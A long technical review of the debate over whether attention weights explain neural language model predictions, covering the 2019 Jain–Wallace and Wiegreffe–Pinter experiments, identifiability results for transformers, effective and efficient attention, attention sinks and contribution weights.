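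They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.37 means that the measures rank about 68% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure, with a slash separating the two classes of each dataset.

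| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, word-by-word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Baseball / hockey | 115 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes (no / yes) | 1,858 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anaemia (acute / chronic) | 2,188 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |

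In the discharge summaries, the correlation was statistically significant for every document but never strong. Jain and Wallace attribute the significance to the documents' length, since even a weak correlation differs clearly from zero when there are about 2,000 words to rank.

One objection is that τ counts every pair of words equally. Most words in a long review are irrelevant, and a method's ranking of "the" against "of" is nearly arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the low values. The same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher by 0.2 or more on average. The noise should also have affected the word-by-word models, where attention agreed with gradients much better. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still pick out the few most important words correctly.

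Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, checked only the most important word in each sentence. Their models predicted one party's attitude towards another. The researchers found the word whose masking lowered the model's confidence most, then recorded where it ranked by attention weight. On one of their tasks, ordinary attention did not focus on the words that the model relied on. When they trained the attention to match words that human annotators had marked, it became a better guide to the model's decisions, and performance rose by 4 to 8 points.

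A more serious objection is to the measures that attention was compared against. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a comparison by Neely and colleagues in which several established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another. If that is typical, a method can disagree with gradients without being wrong. Leave-one-out scores are harder to dismiss because they come from ablation, although deleting a word can distort the result, as blanking out part of an image can. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the original paper's comparisons with these measures convincing and criticized the experiments that changed the weights.

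### Changing the weights without changing the prediction

In the simplest of those experiments, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words of a text 100 times, left the hidden states alone, and recorded the median change in the output. This measures only how the output responds. It produces no p-value, so it is not a permutation test in the statistical sense. In one scathing film review, the model gave "waste" a large weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Shuffling also made almost no difference in many other texts where one word had a very large weight.

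They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged. For a text x with original weights α and output ŷ, the search looks for new weights α̃ that

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α̃), ŷ(x, α)) ≤ ε

Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, it is the size of the change in either one's probability. The limit ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The full version of the search finds several alternatives at once and favours ones that differ from each other.

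JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of weights are:

JSD(α, α̃) = ½ Σ αᵢ ln(αᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ α̃ᵢ ln(α̃ᵢ/mᵢ), with m = (α + α̃)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when they put weight on entirely different words.

The earlier example of "a dull film", again with invented numbers, shows how the search can succeed. Suppose a BiLSTM has spread the negative signal from "dull" to its neighbours, giving the three hidden states scores of −4, −5 and −4.5. With the original weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, the total is −4.79 and the probability of a positive review is 0.008. If all the weight moves to "a", the total is −4 and the probability is 0.018. The output has changed by just under 0.01, which is within the limit. The JSD between the old and new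 weights is 0.54. In a model that processed each word separately, "a" might have a score of 0, and moving all the weight there would raise the probability to 0.5.

In the review with "waste", the search moved the attention to "was", and the predicted probability remained 0.01. Across the datasets, Jain and Wallace often found alternative attention weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. These were only slightly harder to find when the original attention gave one word a large weight.

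The diabetes data were a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search found only alternatives fairly close to the original. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries indicate diabetes almost unmistakably, so the prediction changes sharply if the model gives them too little weight. When the model predicted no diabetes, the weights could be changed with as little effect as in the other datasets, perhaps because no particular word indicates the absence of the disease. Wiegreffe and Pinter note another exception in Jain and Wallace's paper. Shuffling had a larger effect on question answering over CNN news articles, where the model chooses among many possible answers.

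### Removing the most heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith tested whether attention weights identify important inputs to the attention layer, regardless of what earlier layers had mixed into those inputs. This is an easier test than identifying important words in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Rescaling keeps the averaged vector at a size the final layer was trained on.

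The data were questions from Yahoo Answers sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp sorted into five or ten ratings. One type of model applied its final attention layer to sentences, usually ten or fewer per document, and another applied it to all the words.

In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted class in only 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. The largest weight therefore gave some indication of which sentence affected the prediction, but in most documents the prediction stayed the same without that sentence. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to classify it.

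To deal with such repetition, they removed items in order of importance until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared four orders: by attention weight, by gradient, by the product of the two, and random. The gradient measures how much the model's confidence in its predicted class would change if an item received slightly more weight. Unlike the attention weight, it therefore accounts for what the item's vector contributes.

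The attention order usually beat the random order but did worse than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder (a layer that mixes information between words), the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

The difference could have been trivial if the two removal orders had diverged only after all the large weights were gone. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, reanalysed the results to check this, measuring the share of total attention removed instead of the number of items. The gap remained substantial. In many documents, the gradient order skipped items with considerable weight, removed one with much less, and still changed the decision sooner.

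Even with the better orders, many items often had to be removed before the predicted class changed. In several combinations of model, dataset and order, the median document kept its predicted class until all or nearly all of its items were gone. When the removed items are hundreds of words, listing them explains little about the prediction, even if the list is correct.

Decisions changed much sooner in models whose encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbours than in models with recurrent encoders. They changed sooner still in models with no encoder, where attention weights were generally at least as good a guide as gradients. Jain and Wallace had found the same contrast with their word-by-word models. Both results suggest that attention weights are a poor guide in large part because recurrent encoders spread information across the text.

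Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, proposed that this happens because training a model to classify whole texts doesn't require each hidden state to stay close to the word at that position. They tried several ways of keeping the two close, such as penalising the distance between a word's input vector and its hidden state, or training the network to predict masked words as well. They report that such changes made attention a more faithful explanation of the model's predictions.

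### Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights in a trained model cannot vary freely, because a component trained together with the rest of the network computes them. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and picked new weights for each text separately, without showing that any single trained model would produce them. Their search's success is unsurprising, since for an average IMDb review of 179 tokens it could adjust 179 weights to keep one number, the prediction, steady.

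They proposed four tests, and applied them to BiLSTMs on the two-class tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each model with every word given equal weight. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the sports posts. They dropped both datasets, writing that attention "is not explanation if you don't need it". SST was borderline, with a fall from 0.831 to 0.822. The scores fell more on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879), anaemia (0.938 to 0.899) and diabetes (0.775 to 0.706).

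This check is useful and takes little compute, but it shows only that a model can do the task without learned attention. A model trained with attention might still depend on it. The result is also a reason to doubt the heatmaps researchers had been publishing for tasks like these, because a heatmap looks just as convincing when the weights are unnecessary.

Eight models trained from different seeds showed how much attention varies by chance. On SST it varied little. On the diabetes dataset, the weights for patients without the disease differed widely between seeds, so finding very different weights that give the same prediction for those patients is less surprising. But a heatmap that changes with the seed is still a poor guide to what indicates the absence of diabetes.

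**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** "Attention is not not Explanation" puts the trained BiLSTM's attention weights, unchanged, into a small network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help such a network. The table gives the network's F1 scores with weights from four sources. The last row uses weights from a model, described below, that was trained to attend to different words.

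| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better than equal weights on every dataset, and better than the weights the simple network learned itself. The gain was large for diabetes and tiny for SST. Because a different model can use the weights to classify, this is good evidence that attention tends to fall on discriminative features. It is weaker evidence that the BiLSTM's own decisions depended on the highlighted words. The BiLSTM could give "dull" a large weight because the word is informative, and still make the same prediction from the hidden state of "a".

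**A second model with different attention.** Finally, they trained a second model to reproduce the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the first one's. Unlike the text-by-text search, this method had to use one set of parameters for every text in the dataset. The table below shows the results at the same setting as the last row of the table above.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
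|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| F1, second model | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Average change in output (TVD) | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Average JSD between attention weights | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |

For comparison, second models trained only to match the original model's predictions had attention weights with an average JSD of 0.04 to 0.10 from the original's.

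Wiegreffe and Pinter rightly emphasise that the text-by-text search exaggerated how freely the weights can change, since it found more distant weights with less loss of accuracy in imitating the original predictions. Still, these figures support their opponents more than the title of their paper suggests. On IMDb, a single ordinary-looking model classified reviews as well as the original did, with attention weights almost as far from the original's as possible. At this setting, F1 fell much only on diabetes, where a gentler setting kept it at 0.775 with a JSD of 0.41.

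Their best reply is in the last row of the frozen-weights table. The second model's weights were mostly useless to the simple network, and on SST and IMDb they were much worse than equal weights. So the alternative weights were not as good as the originals. Anaemia was an exception, which they attributed to the few telltale words in such records and the uneven class sizes. But the second model was itself accurate, so a reader shown its heatmaps would have seen a good classifier apparently concentrating on uninformative words.

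Tutek and Šnajder repeated the two-model experiment but decided they could conclude little from it. Forcing the second model to copy the first one's predictions, including its mistakes, may make it rely on the same patterns in the data, which would understate how different its attention could be. A high JSD is also ambiguous. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", moving all the weight from one word to the other produces a large divergence between two equally sensible heatmaps.

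### The same tests on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the original experiments on hospital records. Two of the three also wrote the first study, so this was not an independent replication, but the data were new and the stakes of a misleading explanation were higher. The models used the notes of intensive-care patients to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions the patient had. They used the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery to predict complications after each operation.

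Adding attention to an LSTM raised the AUROC by about 0.1 on all five tasks, for example from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year. This partly answers the complaint that the original datasets did not need attention, but the test did not compare learned weights with equal ones. A recurrent network without attention normally classifies from its final state, so some of the gain may come from averaging over the whole document, whatever the weights. Logistic regression on word counts did about as well as the LSTM with attention (0.82 for death within a year).

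The other results resembled the earlier ones. Attention's correlation with gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 in the recurrent models and from 0.55 to 0.89 in the word-by-word models. The correlation was significant in every document, but the documents averaged more than 2,500 words, and at that length even a weak correlation can be significant. Shuffling the weights or deliberately altering them left most predictions unchanged.

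Jain and colleagues also replaced the learned weights with weights from the logistic regression, so that words that more strongly predicted either outcome got more attention. They made the swap after training, so the rest of the network had never been trained with such weights.

| Task | AUROC, learned weights | AUROC, weights from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.71 | 0.69 |
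| Death within a year | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The new weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, but performance fell substantially only for the 25 conditions. This is a fairer experiment than moving attention to "was", because the replacement weights also fall on medically informative words. A doctor could receive two plausible heatmaps for the same prediction and be unable to tell from the prediction which to believe.

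### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Jain and Wallace considered the possibility of two such heatmaps decisive. They wrote that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a reader who sees "waste" highlighted should not conclude that it was the reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides one explanation, possibly among several, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

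An attention heatmap is supposed to explain one particular network. If a separate network classifies film reviews the same way with different attention weights, this shows that the task has more than one solution, but the first network's heatmap could still be accurate. Similarly, if one doctor diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and another does so by listening to the patient's chest, the second doctor's method doesn't show that the first doctor misreported theirs.

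The shuffling and search experiments are different because they change the attention weights inside a single network. If the prediction stays the same whichever words get the most weight, the original weights don't explain it. A word such as "waste" may still be the reason for the prediction, however, because a BiLSTM can copy its effect into the hidden states of other words.

A prediction can therefore depend on the highlighted word even if it barely changes when the attention weights do. Changing the weights after the encoder has read the text tests only whether the weights matter. To test whether "waste" matters, you have to remove it before the encoder reads the review, as the leave-one-out experiment does. So the correlations in the first table are more relevant evidence about words than the altered heatmaps, although the heatmaps received more notice. The correlations are well above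 zero on most datasets, but much too low for a reader to trust the ranking in an individual text.

Uniqueness is too strict a requirement, since several inputs can each be enough to produce a decision. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but maintain that a model should then highlight all of the sufficient inputs. They also concede that the attention layer might rarely or never produce their altered weights. Their argument still supports a narrower but important conclusion, that one cannot say a model made its prediction because it attended to a particular word when very different weights would have given the same output.

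Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that some accounts of explanation require only plausibility, and that rival heatmaps are no objection under those accounts. This defends attention maps for a purpose their readers usually don't have. Bibal and colleagues cover research showing that developers can train a model so that its attention misleads people about what the model uses. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternatives they found should make researchers cautious when the goal is faithfulness. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of their paper, warns against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and recommends testing each model and task separately.

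### The dispute since transformers took over

Transformers also mix information between positions, which caused most of the trouble in the recurrent models, but they may depend more on their attention weights. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that altering the learned weights had little effect in recurrent models that classify a single text. The same change considerably harmed translation, tasks comparing two texts, and networks built on self-attention, the kind that transformers use. This harm shows that the weights matter to the computation as a whole, but not that the most heavily weighted word matters most.

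In 2024, Serrano judged the findings for transformers to be as mixed as the earlier ones. Recent papers mostly agree. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that attention-based methods were accurate for some language models and very inaccurate for others at identifying which parts of a supplied text the model had used. It also treats some heads as more useful than others for this purpose. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes raw attention as "not always faithful" and notes that methods combining it with gradients do better, much as the combined ranking did for Serrano and Smith. Sarpong and Commey still cite the 2019 result that different weights can give the same prediction, a problem that has a more exact mathematical form in transformers.

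Some of the new evidence shows the reverse of the 2019 experiments, with similar attention accompanying different behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a particular word. When the model would otherwise very probably have used the word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 if the model used it anyway and 0.012 if the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads, but a heatmap of them would have looked the same whether or not the instruction worked.

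*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether researchers can use one language model to explain another's answers. When the researchers deleted single words instead of whole sentences, the models' agreement on the effects of deletion fell from 0.451 to 0.168, while their agreement on attention hardly changed. Nearly all of the fall came from disagreement about which direction a deletion pushed the answer, and single words may have effects too small to measure reliably. Even so, two models can attend to a text in much the same way and respond differently when a word is deleted.

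Kadem and Zheng describe a debate that began with pictures of attention, moved to the 2019 critiques and the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, and then turned to interventions on individual heads. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the original studies mostly used classifiers and mainly tested how sensitive the output was to altered weights. Its own experiments use language models that generate text. They first confirm that an intervention has redirected 16% to 24% of the attention, then check whether the model's behaviour changes in the direction that its attention weights would predict.

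## Transformer language models: a token's attention weight and its effect on the output

The 2019 classifiers had one attention layer. A large language model has hundreds of heads in dozens of layers, so the effect of a single attention weight depends on the value vectors in its head and on how later layers process the head's output.

### Two tokens and their values

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works through the smallest case. Suppose that an amount δ of weight moves from token 2 to token 1 while everything else stays fixed. The head's output changes by

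δ(v₁ − v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two value vectors. If the vectors are equal, the output stays the same however much weight moves. Suppose a review contains "dull" twice, and both copies have the same value vector. A head could give the first copy 0.6 and the second 0.1, or the reverse, and pass on exactly the same information. The two heatmaps would look quite different.

A token with a large weight also adds little to the output when its value vector is close to zero, as in the earlier example where "dull" had a value of (0, 0). Large values can also cancel. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.4 and their values are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their contributions sum to zero, although removing either token would change the output a great deal.

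Chedid adds that a change in the head's output need not change the prediction, because the later computation may be insensitive to it.

### When different weights give the same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a more general version of the equal-values result. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. A text of 128 tokens has 128 weights to determine. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 numbers (the head dimension), so the output gives 64 equations, and the weights must also sum to 1, which gives one more. There are therefore at least 63 independent ways to change the weights without changing the head's output or anything after it. For n tokens and a head dimension of d, the number is at least n − d − 1.

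The weights must also stay non-negative. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps every weight positive, and there are infinitely many alternative sets of weights.

In a hypothetical attention head with a head dimension of 1, four tokens have values of 0, 1, 2 and 10, and attention weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The output is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.13. Weights of 0.889, 0.100, 0.010 and 0.001 also give 0.13, although the second token's weight is ten times as large and the fourth token's weight is a tenth as large.

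Jain and Wallace found an approximate version of this result by searching, since their search allowed the prediction to move slightly. The proof doesn't establish how far the alternatives are from the original weights, and a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token may have only alternatives close to the original. The proof also doesn't show that the head could produce them. A BERT head computes its 128 weights from a query of 64 numbers, so it cannot produce most conceivable sets of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no trained model would produce applies here too.

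### Effective and efficient attention

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In the four-token example, this leaves weights of 0, 0.0012, 0.0025 and 0.0124. The first token's weight falls from 0.97 to zero because its value is zero. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1.

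Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute effective attention. The analyst uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output, then subtracts the part of the weights that lies along them. The method is slow because the analyst has to repeat it for each of BERT's 144 heads.

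Effective attention removes only weight that has exactly no effect on the output. Texts of fewer than 64 tokens usually have no such weight, and Brunner and colleagues found that raw and effective attention were identical at those lengths and diverged as texts grew longer. A token with a tiny but non-zero value vector can therefore keep its full weight in a short text.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object to effective attention for a different reason. They think people can interpret weights as a mixture only if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They also want only one set of weights to produce each output, so that different weights would have meant a different prediction.

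Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the part of the weights that can change without affecting the output or the total weight. The result sums to 1, and any two sets of weights that give the same output from the same values have the same efficient attention. Efficient attention can be negative. In the four-token example, it is 0.41, 0.36, 0.31 and −0.09, so Naim and Asher's proof that it is never negative is wrong.

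Another drawback is that the first token in the example has the largest score, even though its value is zero and it adds nothing to the output. Brunner and colleagues had considered this variant but set it aside because they found it unclear how to interpret it. Uniqueness alone is easy to achieve, since any fixed rule for picking one of the infinitely many sets would provide it.

Naim and Asher tested their method on classifiers like those from 2019, not on transformers. Replacing the weights with efficient attention changed the predictions by only 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square), which confirms the algebra. They attribute this small change to approximation errors. Replacing each weight α with 1 − α changed the predictions much more, which shows that the predictions depend on the attention layer's output. Neither result shows that the words with the highest efficient attention matter most.

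### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that receive large weights regardless of the text's content. In BERT's middle layers, the main sink is the separator, a token that marks the end of each sentence. In the last layers, commas and periods also receive large weights. Brunner and colleagues found that the peak on the separator disappeared from effective attention, the part of the weights that can affect a head's output, so that peak had made no difference to the heads' outputs.

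Sun and Marasović checked this on five language tasks. They used an image classifier to sort BERT's attention tables by their visual pattern. A vertical stripe means nearly every token attends to the same one or two tokens, which are mostly separators. On the four tasks that compare two texts, 37% to 47% of the raw tables had vertical stripes, compared with 9% to 17% of the effective ones. On the fifth task, which classifies the sentiment of single sentences, the share fell only from 18% of the raw tables to 15% of the effective ones.

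The classification token also attracts a lot of weight, and it kept that weight after the correction. Sun and Marasović note that Kobayashi and colleagues had corrected for values differently, by scaling each weight by vector length. In that analysis, the separator, punctuation and classification token all contributed little. The two corrections are both reasonable, but they give different results for the classification token, which a BERT classifier uses to make its prediction.

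In models that generate text, the main sink is the first token. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* shows how this sink can distort an average. In the three models with full results, the average weight on a token 80 positions back was 82% to 92% lower than on a token 5 positions back. At 100 positions, the average jumped to 3.7 times the five-position figure in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 2.6 times in OPT-1.3B, because the experiment's sampling method had included the first token at that distance. The paper excludes that distance from its analysis, but an automated group test could easily have reported the jump as a discovery.

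### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine a token's attention weight with the length and direction of its value vector. A token's contribution weight is

c = α × (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) × cos θ

where α is the attention weight, ‖v‖ is the length of the value vector (after the head's final matrix), ‖o‖ is the length of the output, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contribution weight is the fraction of the output that the token supplies, measured along the output's own direction. Contribution weights sum to 1 and can be negative.

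The table applies the formula to "a dull film", the worked example in which the output was (−1.24, 1.40).

| Token | Attention weight | Length relative to output | Cosine | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.090 | 0.53 | −0.66 | −0.03 |
| dull | 0.665 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| film | 0.245 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

"Dull" still comes first, and "a" now has a small negative score because its value vector points away from the output. In a layer with several heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone usually compare each value vector with the combined output of all the heads. The scores then sum to 1 across the layer, so a head that adds little to the layer's output gets a small share of the total. Attention weights, by contrast, sum to 1 within every head, including heads that add almost nothing.

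To test the measure, researchers scored each token in each head by its average contribution to later positions. They then set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero, layer by layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the measure is good, removing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity sharply (the comprehensiveness test), and removing the lowest-scoring tokens should leave it almost unchanged (the sufficiency test).

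They compared four measures: raw attention, attention multiplied by value length, the same product divided by the length of the output, and the size of the contribution weight. The models were Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, and the texts were school maths problems and educational web pages. Contribution weights did best on both tests in every model, on both kinds of text and at every removal rate. Raw attention did worst. Adding value length helped, and adding direction helped more. On several question-answering benchmarks, LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy with more tokens removed when the tokens were chosen by contribution weight.

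The main tests never deleted sink tokens, because deleting them disproportionately worsens the results for attention-based measures. Raw attention still did worst, even without its most obvious disadvantage.

The tests work by deleting value vectors, so they favour measures that use values. They also rank positions within a layer, and in the upper layers a position no longer represents a single word. Because the results are averages over whole texts, they are weak evidence of how reliable the ranking is for a single prediction.

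Cunningham and Muça Cirone also measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each part of the formula accounts for. For tokens after the first, attention alone accounts for 45%, and attention combined with direction accounts for 83%. For the first token, attention alone accounts for only 8%. These percentages describe the parts of the formula and don't add evidence that it predicts behaviour.

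### Sinks are not always inert

The usual account is that attention sinks add almost nothing to the output because their value vectors are tiny. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the direction of those vectors matters too. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector tends to point away from the other tokens' vectors (average cosine about −0.2), while those vectors tend to point the same way as one another (about 0.2).

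Suppose each token's value is a single number. If the first token, which is the sink, has a value of −0.2 and the others average 1, a head that gives the sink a weight of α has an output of (1 − α) − 0.2α. The output is zero when α is about 0.83 and negative when α is larger. Real vectors are not exactly opposed, so they only partly cancel, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that outputs were smallest when the sink's weight was well below 1.

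They then shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily, whereas it should have changed little if the sink were inert. They propose that many small weights on ordinary tokens add up to an unwanted push in a shared direction, and that the sink cancels it. The experiment shows that the model uses the sink's value vector, but it is weaker evidence that the vector cancels this push. Analysts can still leave sinks out when they compare groups, but this does not imply that the model could do without them.

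### For or against a class

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a token counts for or against a prediction. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give an example from a sentiment classifier. Seven explanation methods, two of them based on attention, marked the word "questionable" as highly significant. Only two of the seven, neither of which uses attention weights, showed that the word counted against a positive verdict. One was LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the results, and the other multiplies each input by its gradient.

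Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. For each example, they removed the input with the largest attention weight and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence should fall if the input supported the answer, so they counted any rise as a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input.

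They also multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, as Serrano and Smith had. Unlike the weight, the gradient can be negative. The table shows the percentage of violations on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images.

| Score used to choose the input | Yelp | AG News | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
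| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The second row always uses the same input as the first, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing the sign. The third row never gives a negative score, but it often uses a different input, and that input more often supports the answer. Attention therefore doesn't show the direction of an input's effect here and, separately, the input it selects often isn't the most influential.

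Liu and colleagues used recurrent and convolutional networks for text, and tested transformers only on the questions about images, alongside two other models. A violation can also be very small, since any rise in confidence counts. Even so, an image region that a heatmap highlights as the reason for an answer may quite often have made that answer less likely.

Contribution weights can be negative, but their sign shows only whether a token adds to or subtracts from the layer's output, not whether it supports a class. The output might itself make a class less likely, and a token with a positive contribution weight would then count against that class.

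### The format of retrieved text

Developers often add retrieved facts to a prompt to help a language model answer a question. In *The Structural Attention Tax*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied how the format of those facts affects attention. Their facts came from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple such as "lygodium IsA fern genus". They propose that the rigid, repetitive format of triples draws attention regardless of their content, leaving less for the rest of the prompt.

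The researchers tested Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on commonsense, trivia and multi-step questions. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved examples, the question and, in most conditions, some added text. They recorded how the last layer distributed its attention when the model produced the first token of its answer.

On commonsense questions that Mistral got right without the triples and wrong with them, relevant triples received 10.3% of the attention and unrelated triples 7.7%. Neutral sentences of similar length received about 3%. The solved examples received 22.8% of the attention when the prompt had no added text, 13.3% with relevant triples and 14.0% with unrelated ones.

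Relevance made less difference than one might expect. But the neutral sentences differed from the triples in content as well as format, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of format. A better test in the same paper used the relevant triples rewritten as ordinary sentences.

| Model | Questions | Attention to triples | Attention to the same facts as sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Commonsense | 9.9% | 9.4% |
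| Mistral-7B | Multi-step | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Trivia | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Commonsense | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Multi-step | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Trivia | 5.0% | 3.6% |

In LLaMA, the sentences received 17% to 29% less attention than the triples. In Mistral, there was no consistent difference. Attention to the solved examples hardly recovered in either model; the largest rise was from 13.3% to 14.0%, and sometimes it fell. So format has some effect, but much less than the threefold gap between triples and neutral sentences suggests.

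Triples also received similar attention whether they helped or hurt. On the commonsense questions, Mistral gave them 10.3% of its attention when they made a correct answer wrong and 9.6% when they corrected a wrong one. For example, one question asked where people often keep travelling clothes, and a triple about a bedroom closet led the model away from the correct answer, "luggage". An attention map could show that the model had used the triple, but not that the triple had misled it.

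Zhang and Zhang did not change the attention weights, so they cannot tell whether the loss of attention to the solved examples affected any answers. Overall, relevant triples had little effect on accuracy. Of six comparisons with 1,000 questions each, only LLaMA's on the multi-step questions showed a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In that comparison, the triples changed 37 answers from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong.

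### Giving function words more attention

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* changed the attention weights. It started from the idea that function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) relay context from earlier in a text. If they do this by receiving attention, giving them more attention might help a model use that context.

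The intervention added a constant of at most 2 to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. At the strongest setting, the average weight on function words five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. These percentages are relative to a small starting weight, not shares of the model's total attention.

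GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant improvement. LLaMA-3B did worse by up to 5.0 percentage points, but that result is based on two seeds. OPT improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and did worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. The paper concludes that average attention describes what a model does but does not cause it.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The paper reports these results as percentage changes in "degradation", which it defines elsewhere as the fall in attention weight with distance, so it is unclear whether they measure the models' predictions. The paper also confirmed the increase in attention at only five positions, whereas many of the null results are for distances of 40 or more.

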